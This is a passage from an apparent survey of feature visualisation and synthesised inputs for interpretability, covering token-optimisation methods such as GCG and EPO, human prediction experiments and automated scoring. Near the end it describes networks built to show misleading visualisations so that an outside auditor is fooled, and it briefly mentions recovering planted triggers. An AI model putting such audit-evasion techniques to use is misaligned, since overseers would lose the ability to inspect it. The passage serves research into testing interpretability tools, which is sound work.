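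If these units aren't arbitrary mixtures, what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation could explain why they respond to such different things. A unit learns to respond to one thing, then to related things, then to things related to those. In 高允毅's illustration, a unit for yellow rape flowers might come to respond to other yellow objects, round ones, dogs in flower fields and eventually green broccoli. Anyone who saw only the rape flowers and the broccoli would suspect an arbitrary mixture, though each step made sense. Telling the two explanations apart requires watching the unit develop during training, because the finished unit can have several separate peaks under either one. Finding all the peaks requires varied starting points or a diversity term in both cases.

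Two experiments provide evidence about which explanation is better for image networks. In the first, Cammarata changed InceptionV1's architecture but not its size or training data. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99–100% were in the new version. Superposition due to a shortage of neurons can't easily explain this, since the number of neurons had not grown. In the second, which 高允毅 describes, the team cut the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable, though broader than the original ones. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten separate curve detectors. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together, these ten should have been badly mixed.

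These results also challenge the use of latents. The team found that sparse autoencoder latents responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons did, and suggested that some of the apparent untangling was an artefact of the autoencoder. Gorton's missing curve detectors support the use of latents, because they had no counterpart among the neurons. But in both bodies of work, "interpretable" is a judgement subject to Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, so a count of 99% depends on how broad a description the person counting will accept.

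The essay extends the argument to language models with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's strong activations in one direction) have one main job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant function, but accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

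## Synthesising text for language models

The searches for images all change the input in small steps, but text can't change that way. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt feature visualisation to a language model. They point out that a pixel can turn gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers stored in a table. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers, but almost none of the lists it could reach belong to a token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1). If the search starts at (1, 1), the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the step size is 0.1, one step leads to (1.05, 0.98). No token has that embedding, and rounding to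 the nearest one returns the search to (1, 1).

Without rounding, the optimised embeddings end up far from those of any real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that embeddings optimised for a small network had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

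*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) ran the unconstrained search on 924 neurons of BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. The optimised inputs, each one token long, produced a mean activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.28. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The nearest word was almost never the word that activated the neuron most.

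Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. That may be true, but the optimised inputs are weak evidence for it, because BERT never receives anything like them. They may be the textual equivalent of fooling images, as the paper acknowledges. The search worked better when it targeted more neurons at once. For each of 100 words, they picked the 250 neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised one input for the whole group. The word nearest to that input was the original one in 67% of cases, compared with none for groups of ten neurons.

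### Mixtures of tokens

One way to stay closer to real words is to let each position in the text hold a mixture of tokens. The search adjusts a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the network receives the average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities can change smoothly, but the search still has to end with one token at each position. The Gumbel-softmax method pushes it towards a choice by replacing the probabilities p with

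p̃ = softmax( (log p + g) / τ )

where g is random noise, drawn separately for each token, and τ is a number called the temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Ignoring the noise, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 turns them into about 0.98 and 0.02. The noise gives the less probable token a chance, putting it ahead in 40% of draws. Lowering the temperature during the search moves it from broad mixtures to nearly single tokens.

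Poerner and colleagues applied this to a network trained on image captions. Half of the network predicted the next word, and the other half predicted the visual content of the scene. They synthesised five-word inputs that produced significantly higher activations in both halves than the best five-word sequences in a corpus. For an output unit that predicts the word "race", the best corpus sequence was "finish line at a horse", which had an activation of 9.45. The synthesised sequence reached 13.32 and mentioned both horses and motorcycles, so the corpus alone would have suggested too narrow a description of the unit.

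The same method largely failed on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated a neuron most, which should have made it easy to do at least as well. Some runs increased the activation, but many ended with a lower one, even when only one word could change. In one case they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had given "hands" a very low weight early on, and as the temperature fell, the only remaining candidates were three fragments of words that barely activated the neuron.

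For example, suppose a unit's activation is the smaller of the two numbers in an embedding, and the vocabulary contains (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.8). An equal mixture of the first two is (1, 1), which gives an activation of 1, so the search drops the third token. But when the search has to choose a single token, both of the remaining ones give an activation of 0, while the dropped token would have given 0.8.

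Bäuerle and Wexler also suspected that some neurons respond to one token but not to its neighbours in embedding space, so the gradient provides little guidance for the search. They found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens most similar to it. Matching the activations of a whole layer, as in activation inversion for images, worked better. They recovered much of a sentence from BERT's early layers, and at some later layers "duties" became "interests" and "sites" became "venues". As with Baeumel and colleagues' groups of neurons, a target of many activations guides the search better than a single neuron does.

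### Ranking token swaps with the gradient

More recent methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. If g is the gradient with respect to the current embedding, the predicted gain from a swap is

g · (new embedding − old embedding)

In the three-token vocabulary, the gradient at (1, 1) is (0.5, −0.2). Its dot product with (2, 0) is 1.0 and with (1, 1) is 0.3, so replacing (1, 1) with (2, 0) should raise the activation by 0.7. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, which is enough to score every possible single-token swap in the text.

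The prediction assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the old token to the new one. Suppose the unit's activation is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₁² − 0.2x₂, which has the same gradient at (1, 1). Moving to (2, 0) then raises the activation by only 0.2. The token (3, 1) has a higher predicted gain, 1.0, but moving to it lowers the activation by 1.0. The search therefore has to run the network on the best-ranked candidates and measure the activation each one produces. In Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the basic version of this method, each round samples from the highest-ranked swaps, tests each sampled swap in a forward pass and keeps the best.

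Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the ranking works on sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, those near the top were hardly more likely to improve the activation than those near the bottom, though the largest improvements were mostly near the top. The gradient also scored many useful tokens too low, particularly punctuation and formatting. The ranking is better than picking tokens at random, but a search that tests only a few top-ranked swaps will miss many good ones.

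### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

A search that maximises only the activation usually returns gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a regulariser for fluency and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). Its objective for a text t of n tokens is

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where f(t) is the unit's activation and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The average of −log p is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its cross-entropy is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the cross-entropy, which here is 4.

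The best value of λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO searches with several values at once.

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, and eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the objective and list the 512 best-ranked tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by swapping one token for another from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
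5. For each λ, keep the variant with the highest objective. The same variant may win for several values.
6. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a random λ, keep only the best text for it and rebuild the population from that text.

The restarts help because the search often gets stuck. This happens, for example, when a word is made of two tokens. Swapping either token alone produces nonsense, so the search never goes on to swap both.

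EPO returns a frontier, the set of texts for which it found no alternative that was both more fluent and more activating. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, the frontier included "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 4.95 and a cross-entropy of 4.44, and "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 6.78 and a cross-entropy of 9.59. The second text has the higher objective when λ is 0.1 (5.82 against 4.51), and the first has the higher objective when λ is 1 (0.51 against −2.81). Both texts end in "not escaped entirely un", which is a hint about what the neuron responds to.

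Thompson and colleagues tried three kinds of target in Pythia-12B. The first was an output token, and they maximised its score minus that of its strongest competitor. They rejected any text containing the target word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it. For "dog", the results included "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which made "dog" the model's most likely next token.

The second kind of target was a neuron. Sixty runs of EPO on one that responds to phrases such as "for example" showed that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie example, if" activate it strongly. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the synthesised texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. But the highest activation in a single run varied from 2.4 to 10.2,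 so one run could easily have missed the pattern. Below an activation of 5, the neuron responded to many unrelated things. For another neuron, the synthesised texts also had higher activations than the dataset passages, but they did not make its function clear.

The third kind was a random direction in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. They tested 50 directions at each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO's text matched the directions better than the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they required a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end for normal text, the real passages did slightly better, so EPO's advantage on these directions came from unusual text.

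### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that write or edit text to produce a chosen effect in a language model. It has 205 tasks that use sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, 500 in which the method rewrites a sentence in a story to change the word the model predicts next, and 10 that involve recovering planted triggers.

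They also proposed two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to generate more natural variants of its current texts. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a random selection of the others, and uses a second model to fill in the rest.

For the latents, they compared these methods with plain EPO, GCG, GPT-4o on its own and the dataset passages that activate each latent most. They scored activation relative to the highest in the dataset, and counted a text as fluent if its cross-entropy was between 3 and 9, with the lower limit meant to exclude repetition. The table covers the 102 Gemma latents. The middle column gives the mean activation of the fluent texts, and the last column gives the share of each method's texts that were fluent, calculated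 from the reported counts.

| Method | Mean relative activation | Share within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 86% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 86% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 90% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 41% |
| Dataset passages | 0.85 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 43% |

The means are not very reliable. At least one dataset passage scored 35 times the supposed dataset maximum, so something went wrong with the scale for some latents. Comparing methods on the same latent avoids this problem and gives a similar ranking. EPO-Inpainting beat the dataset passages on 97% of latents and beat plain EPO on 60%, though the confidence interval for the 60% figure extends down to almost 50%.

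The fluency limits are also questionable. They exclude a fifth of the dataset passages, even though these are real text. At the other end, a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. That would admit one of Thompson and colleagues' texts, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", if the two models gave it similar probabilities. Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy against the ratings of five people and found a correlation of 0.94, but the 80 texts came from the story task. The correlation supports the ranking of texts by fluency more than it supports the choice of limits.

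GPT-4o did badly on the latents, although it had a description of each one and the top dataset passages. Sometimes the description misled it. One latent responded mostly to the number "1". Its published description did not make this clear, but the EPO methods found it from the activations. In another case, the top passages suggested that the latent responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more.

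In the story task, GPT-4o was told the target word and beat EPO on 88% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83%. About 95% of its sentences fell within the fluency limits, compared with 76% for EPO-Assist and 40% for EPO. A high score on this task doesn't always mean that the new sentence makes sense in the story. In one story, economists were meant to find a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound", but EPO produced text about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO simply inserted the target word.

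### Work on latents in 2026

Cardoso and colleagues tested their method, ADAPT, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT first grows texts by adding tokens with high probability under the model, keeping the ones that activate the latent most. It then switches at random between token swaps ranked by gradient and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. Three groups of texts develop separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the population. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of latents and than EPO on 79%.

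In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92%. This difference is more likely to come from the number of separate attempts than from ContextBench's fluency limits. Cardoso and colleagues let GCG improve six texts independently and took the best, while EPO's texts tended to become minor variations of one another. In ContextBench, GCG worked on one text at a time. Results depend heavily on the starting text, and even GCG runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the dataset maximum. The fluency limits removed most of GCG's texts in ContextBench, but EPO had the higher mean activation even without them.

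Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether fluency is necessary. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and stronger penalties lowered them more. Three people, including one of the authors, then rated texts for 60 latents on a scale from no visible pattern to an obvious one. A moderate penalty did not significantly improve GCG's ratings. Texts with higher activations were usually easier to interpret (r = 0.645), and ADAPT's texts got the highest ratings. For latents, at least, finding the right tokens seems to matter more than putting them in a natural sentence.

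However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its top dataset passages. The ratings show that people can recognise a known pattern in synthesised text, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. For example, one of ADAPT's texts for a pair of latents contained the phrase "Stark magnet", which would be hard to interpret without knowing that one latent responds to Marvel films, whose characters include Tony Stark, and the other to magnets.

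Other researchers have used synthesised text for different purposes. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses EPO to find fluent prompts that move a model's activations away from a direction associated with a particular persona. *Less is Enough* (2026) synthesises training examples for latents that existing data doesn't activate, and discards any example that doesn't activate its target latent strongly enough. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) similarly uses latents that existing examples don't activate to find gaps in the data that teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests.

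*SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write sentences of 15 to 30 words from a description of a latent, without using the gradient. This is a sensible way to test the description, because sentences that fit an accurate description should activate the latent. It is less suited to finding what the description leaves out, as GPT-4o's failure with the number "1" suggests.

### Synthesised text and dataset passages

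Dataset search takes much less compute than synthesis when there are many units to study, because one pass through the text serves all of them. EPO took about 200 seconds per run on one graphics processor, and ADAPT about 80. At 80 seconds each, synthesising text for the 16,384 latents of a single Gemma layer would take 15 days. Synthesis takes less compute for a handful of units, or for a new direction that nobody has yet searched a dataset for.

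Dataset passages can also mislead. Baeumel and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found BERT neurons that seemed to represent a clear concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. Synthesis doesn't depend on one collection of text in this way, and it can find triggers too rare to appear in a sample, such as "exmaple". It can also separate a subject from the language people usually use to write about it, just as it can separate birds from the branches they appear with in photographs.

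Real passages, like photographs, show more of a unit's normal behaviour, and the "for example" neuron shows how much the strongest activations can leave out. So it seems best to start with real passages, including some that activate the unit only moderately, and use synthesis to test the description they suggest. If a search from several starting points finds strongly activating text that doesn't fit the description, the description is probably too narrow. If it finds none, that is weaker evidence that the description is right, because these searches often get stuck.

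## Experiments on whether the images help people predict a unit

People can find a synthesised image easy to interpret and still be wrong about the unit. The ratings of ADAPT's texts, for example, don't show whether the raters could have predicted what a latent would do next. For image networks, researchers have run more direct tests. They show people images made for a unit and ask how the unit responds to photographs they haven't seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures the usefulness of an explanation in such a test as

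P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The subtraction matters because people can often guess right without any explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first such test on units in the middle of a network. They used InceptionV1 and treated the average activation of a channel as the unit. Each participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one of those that activate the unit most and one of those that activate it least, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. In two conditions, participants also saw nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were synthesised by the method in *Feature Visualization* in one condition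 and were other ImageNet photographs in the other. The third condition had no reference images.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them unfamiliar with convolutional networks, there was no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the first experiment online with some of the same units in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*.

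| Experiment | Participants | References | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 10 | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 23 | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 23 | One high | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online | 260 | Nine high, nine low | 65% | 84% |

The synthesised images clearly contain information about the units, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a simple baseline, worked better every time. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The 82% for synthesised images looks like the top of the range, since the same number of references gave 72% in the second experiment and 65% online.

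Borowski and colleagues included nine units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, to test whether published visualisations look convincing because researchers choose the best units. People did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant, and photographs still helped more than visualisations. With only nine hand-picked units, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

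The photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the photographs in the question. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. But the task also doesn't penalise the mistake that synthesis is meant to prevent. A participant who mistakes a branch detector for a bird detector will still answer correctly by picking the photograph of a bird on a branch.

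### Covering part of a photograph

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task that participants would usually get wrong if they misidentified what a unit detects. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of the image. The square was 90 pixels wide, 40% of the image's width, and had the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy they placed it where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the unit detects branches, for example, somebody who thought it detected birds would choose the copy that still shows the bird, even if the square hides the branch.

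The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for each type of reference. Without references, participants were right 60% of the time. Nine synthesised images raised this to 67%. Nine photographs did about as well, and so did photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit. The only significant difference was between having references and having none.

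Simple rules that ignore the unit came close to these scores. Choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform pixels. The two first authors also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the poor results.

Photographs lost their lead over synthesised images in this task. This suggests that some of their earlier lead came from overall resemblance between photographs, which helps little when both options are copies of the same photograph. If synthesised images isolate what causes the activation better than photographs do, they should have taken the lead here, but they didn't.

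The task may not be sensitive enough to show a small advantage. A square of that size often hides much more than the relevant feature, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the errors came from pairs with similar activations.

### Synthesised images beside photographs

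One defence of feature visualisation is that people can use it with other methods. Olah and colleagues recommended looking at photographs too, and a synthesised image might help people notice which part of the photographs matters.

The covering experiment directly tested this defence. One group saw five photographs and four synthesised images, and did no better than the groups that saw nine photographs or nine synthesised images. This is only weak evidence against the defence, because the synthesised images replaced four photographs instead of being added to nine, and because no type of reference helped much in this task, which left the combination little room to do better. References helped a great deal in the easier task used by Borowski and colleagues, but they left testing the combination for future work.

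Participants also took only about four to nine seconds per question. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether synthesised images help a researcher who works more slowly and deliberately, comparing several images of a unit and then checking them against photographs. But anyone who claims that they do should be able to show it with a similar comparison in which some people get only the photographs.

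*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder latents from six vision transformers. On every trial, participants saw a latent's visualisation, the photographs that activate it most and heatmaps for those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described it in their own words. Clicking on a location is a more precise test than choosing between two large squares. But because every trial included all three kinds of information, participants could have answered well using only the photographs and heatmaps.

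### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers developed much of feature visualisation on InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks to test whether units are easier to predict in larger or newer ones. The networks ranged from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The experiment covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

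People shown photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and those of ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. Neither a larger network nor more training data made a practical difference, even though larger networks have more room to represent each thing separately and so could have had clearer units.

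Settings for synthesising images that were tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks, so Zimmermann and colleagues tuned them for each unit. They made the images as varied as possible while keeping their activations at least as high as that of any photograph. They left out the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the existing method for them. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did for all seven remaining networks. Synthesised images were much more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which is consistent with such networks producing cleaner images, but photographs were still far better.

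People were also poor at telling when the synthesised images had misled them. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesised images. A researcher who feels sure after looking at a synthesised image may therefore have little reason for that confidence.

#### What happens away from the extremes?

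All the results so far come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph has nearly the highest activation in the dataset and the other nearly the lowest. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained version of it, using the same references but less extreme photographs. They first took the more activating photograph from the 99th percentile. This is still a very high activation, since only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would activate the unit more.

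Accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and fell further when the more activating photograph came from the 95th percentile and then the 85th. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not necessarily easy to predict with less extreme images. The high scores in the original task are therefore weak evidence that people understand what a unit does with an ordinary photograph.

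Testing people on moderate activations after showing them only extreme ones could be unfair if the unit behaves differently at each level. Zimmermann and colleagues examined 15 GoogLeNet units and found that the distribution of each unit's activations had one smooth peak, with no separate cluster of very high values. They took this as a sign that the moderate and extreme photographs reflect the same kind of behaviour. This isn't conclusive, because a unit that responds to cats and to cars over the same range of activations would also have a single peak. Even if the unit does behave differently at moderate activations, that would only confirm that extreme examples are a poor guide to the unit's behaviour.

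### A similarity model in place of people

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, so researchers have looked for a way to automate the judging. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) made an early attempt using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. On a ResNet-50, its results matched people's judgements only for the early layers.

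In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a newer model that other researchers had trained to match people's judgements of similarity. It does the same two-photograph task. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the photographs with the higher and lower activation, E⁺ and E⁻ the sets of high and low references, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The method first computes how much closer each photograph is to the high references than to the low ones:

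Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

It then turns the difference between the two into the probability of a correct choice:

p = σ( (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) / 0.16 )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which is 0.5 when u is zero and approaches 1 as u grows. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, and q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ⁺ is 0.2, Δ⁻ is −0.1 and p is about 0.87. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier. But DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so multiplying would limit the score to about 0.65, and the reported scores go up to 0.99. It presumably divides.)

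Zimmermann and colleagues set the constant 0.16 using 5% of the units from the 2023 experiment and compared the scores with people's accuracy. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 for individual units, because each unit had only about 30 human answers, which made its measured accuracy noisy.

They also used the score to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had yet tested. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units and gave them to 236 new participants. People found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder, and their accuracy was close to the predicted values. This is good evidence that the score can replace people in this task, at least when the references are photographs, as they were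 here.

The automatic judge made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (r = −0.54). Scores did not differ systematically between the units in one network's layer and the latents of two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on that layer, even though the latents were meant to improve on the units.

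*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually do worse on its automatic measures, which is hard to reconcile with the negative correlation above. One of these measures, "clarity", estimates how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's example images, and the paper checks its measures against user studies. Clarity and the earlier measure both match people's answers reasonably well, but to different questions, since a set of examples can have an obvious theme without helping anyone predict the next photograph.

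DreamSim's scores track people's accuracy closely, even though it compares whole images and never forms a description of what the unit detects. This also raises a doubt about the human experiments, because people may be doing something similar, matching each photograph to the references it most resembles. The correlation doesn't prove that they are, but such matching would explain why photographs lost their advantage when both options were copies of one photograph.

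A unit can score highly without doing anything useful. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand.

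### Tests of MACO and VITAL

Most of these experiments used the 2017 synthesis method or an adaptation of it, so better images might produce better results. MACO did better than the Fourier method in another covering task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 people recruited online saw either visualisations of a unit or none, then chose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. Both the type of visualisation and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer.

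MACO's advantage is encouraging, but all the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class. Anyone who recognises a ladybird in the visualisation can choose the copy in which the ladybird is less covered, without learning which part of it the network relies on. This is probably easier than predicting a unit in the middle of a network, where there may be no familiar object to recognise. The experiment also compared MACO only with another method of synthesis and with no images, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help more than photographs.

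Görgün and colleagues gave 58 participants three tasks. Participants rated how well an image matched a given word, rated how well the visualisation of an intermediate unit matched photographs that strongly activate it, and described an image in a word or short phrase without any hint. Median similarity scores for these descriptions were more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, and even VITAL's weakest images scored close to 0.5. VITAL also came first in a separate study in which people chose between options.

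The second task favours VITAL because VITAL uses strongly activating photographs as its references. The third is a better test of whether people can tell what an image shows, but participants may correctly describe something that the network ignores, like the arm in the dumbbell example. The two-photograph task at the 99th percentile, where the older images were almost useless, could test whether the clearer images also give people more accurate beliefs.

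### From one unit to the whole network

Someone who could predict one unit perfectly would still leave most of the network unexplained. If a classification depended on ten units and a person predicted each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all ten right only about 11% of the time. Some mistakes wouldn't change the classification, but to predict it the person would also need to know how the network combines the units, which the images don't show.

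*Understanding AI from the Inside* separately defines "debugging utility" as the probability that people fix an error in a network when they have an explanation, minus the probability that they fix it without one. None of the experiments above required people to fix an error. A closer test is to ask people to identify a fault planted in a network. Asking them to predict the network's labels for ordinary photographs would be a poor substitute, because an accurate classifier usually gives the label that a person would give anyway. A prediction test would need photographs that the network mislabels.

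## Why a synthesised image can misrepresent a unit

A synthesised image shows where a unit's activation is highest, which can be a poor guide to its activation elsewhere. Suppose a unit has one input, x, and natural inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its activation is x on natural inputs and zero outside that range, except for a spike that reaches 100 at x = 5. A second unit has the same spike, but its activation on natural inputs is 1 − x. Both units have their maximum at x = 5, yet they rank natural inputs in opposite orders, so the maximum does not show how either unit behaves between 0 and 1.

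In one dimension, a gradient search would find this spike only if it started on the spike's slopes. The risk of finding such a spike is greater in an image network, because the search usually starts from noise, which is already outside the range of photographs. Restricting the search to natural inputs would distinguish the two units, returning 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The usual constraints push the search toward natural inputs, but none guarantees a natural image.

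### Networks built as counterexamples

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately built image networks with this kind of hidden spike in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during a visualisation search. Its output made each class unit respond to its own class in photographs and to something else during a search. The visualisations then showed the wrong classes, or the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

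A second construction needed no classifier. It relied on the large gap between the activations that a search reaches and those that photographs produce. It gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

These examples show that a network can perform well on photographs whatever its visualisations look like. They don't show that ordinary visualisations are wrong, since nobody would build such a network by accident. The possibility still matters to an outside auditor inspecting a network that somebody else trained, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for that job. Later work, including *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) and *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), also changed units' visualisations while leaving the networks'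 performance nearly intact. Checking which photographs activate a unit most is not a complete safeguard either, since Nanfack and colleagues have changed those photographs without changing the unit's visualisation.

### Does the network process the images like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem by comparing how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and synthesised images of the same class. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as a photograph of a cat does.

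They used Spearman correlation, which ranks all the activations in a layer for each of two images and measures how well the rankings agree. They then put the result for each layer on a scale set by photographs:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of one class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, for example, the similarity would be 0.2. A similarity of 1 means a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does.

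The comparison covered ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with ten visualisations of each, made by the method in *Feature Visualization*. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers may not matter much, because a visualisation can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the similarity was also low in layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects.

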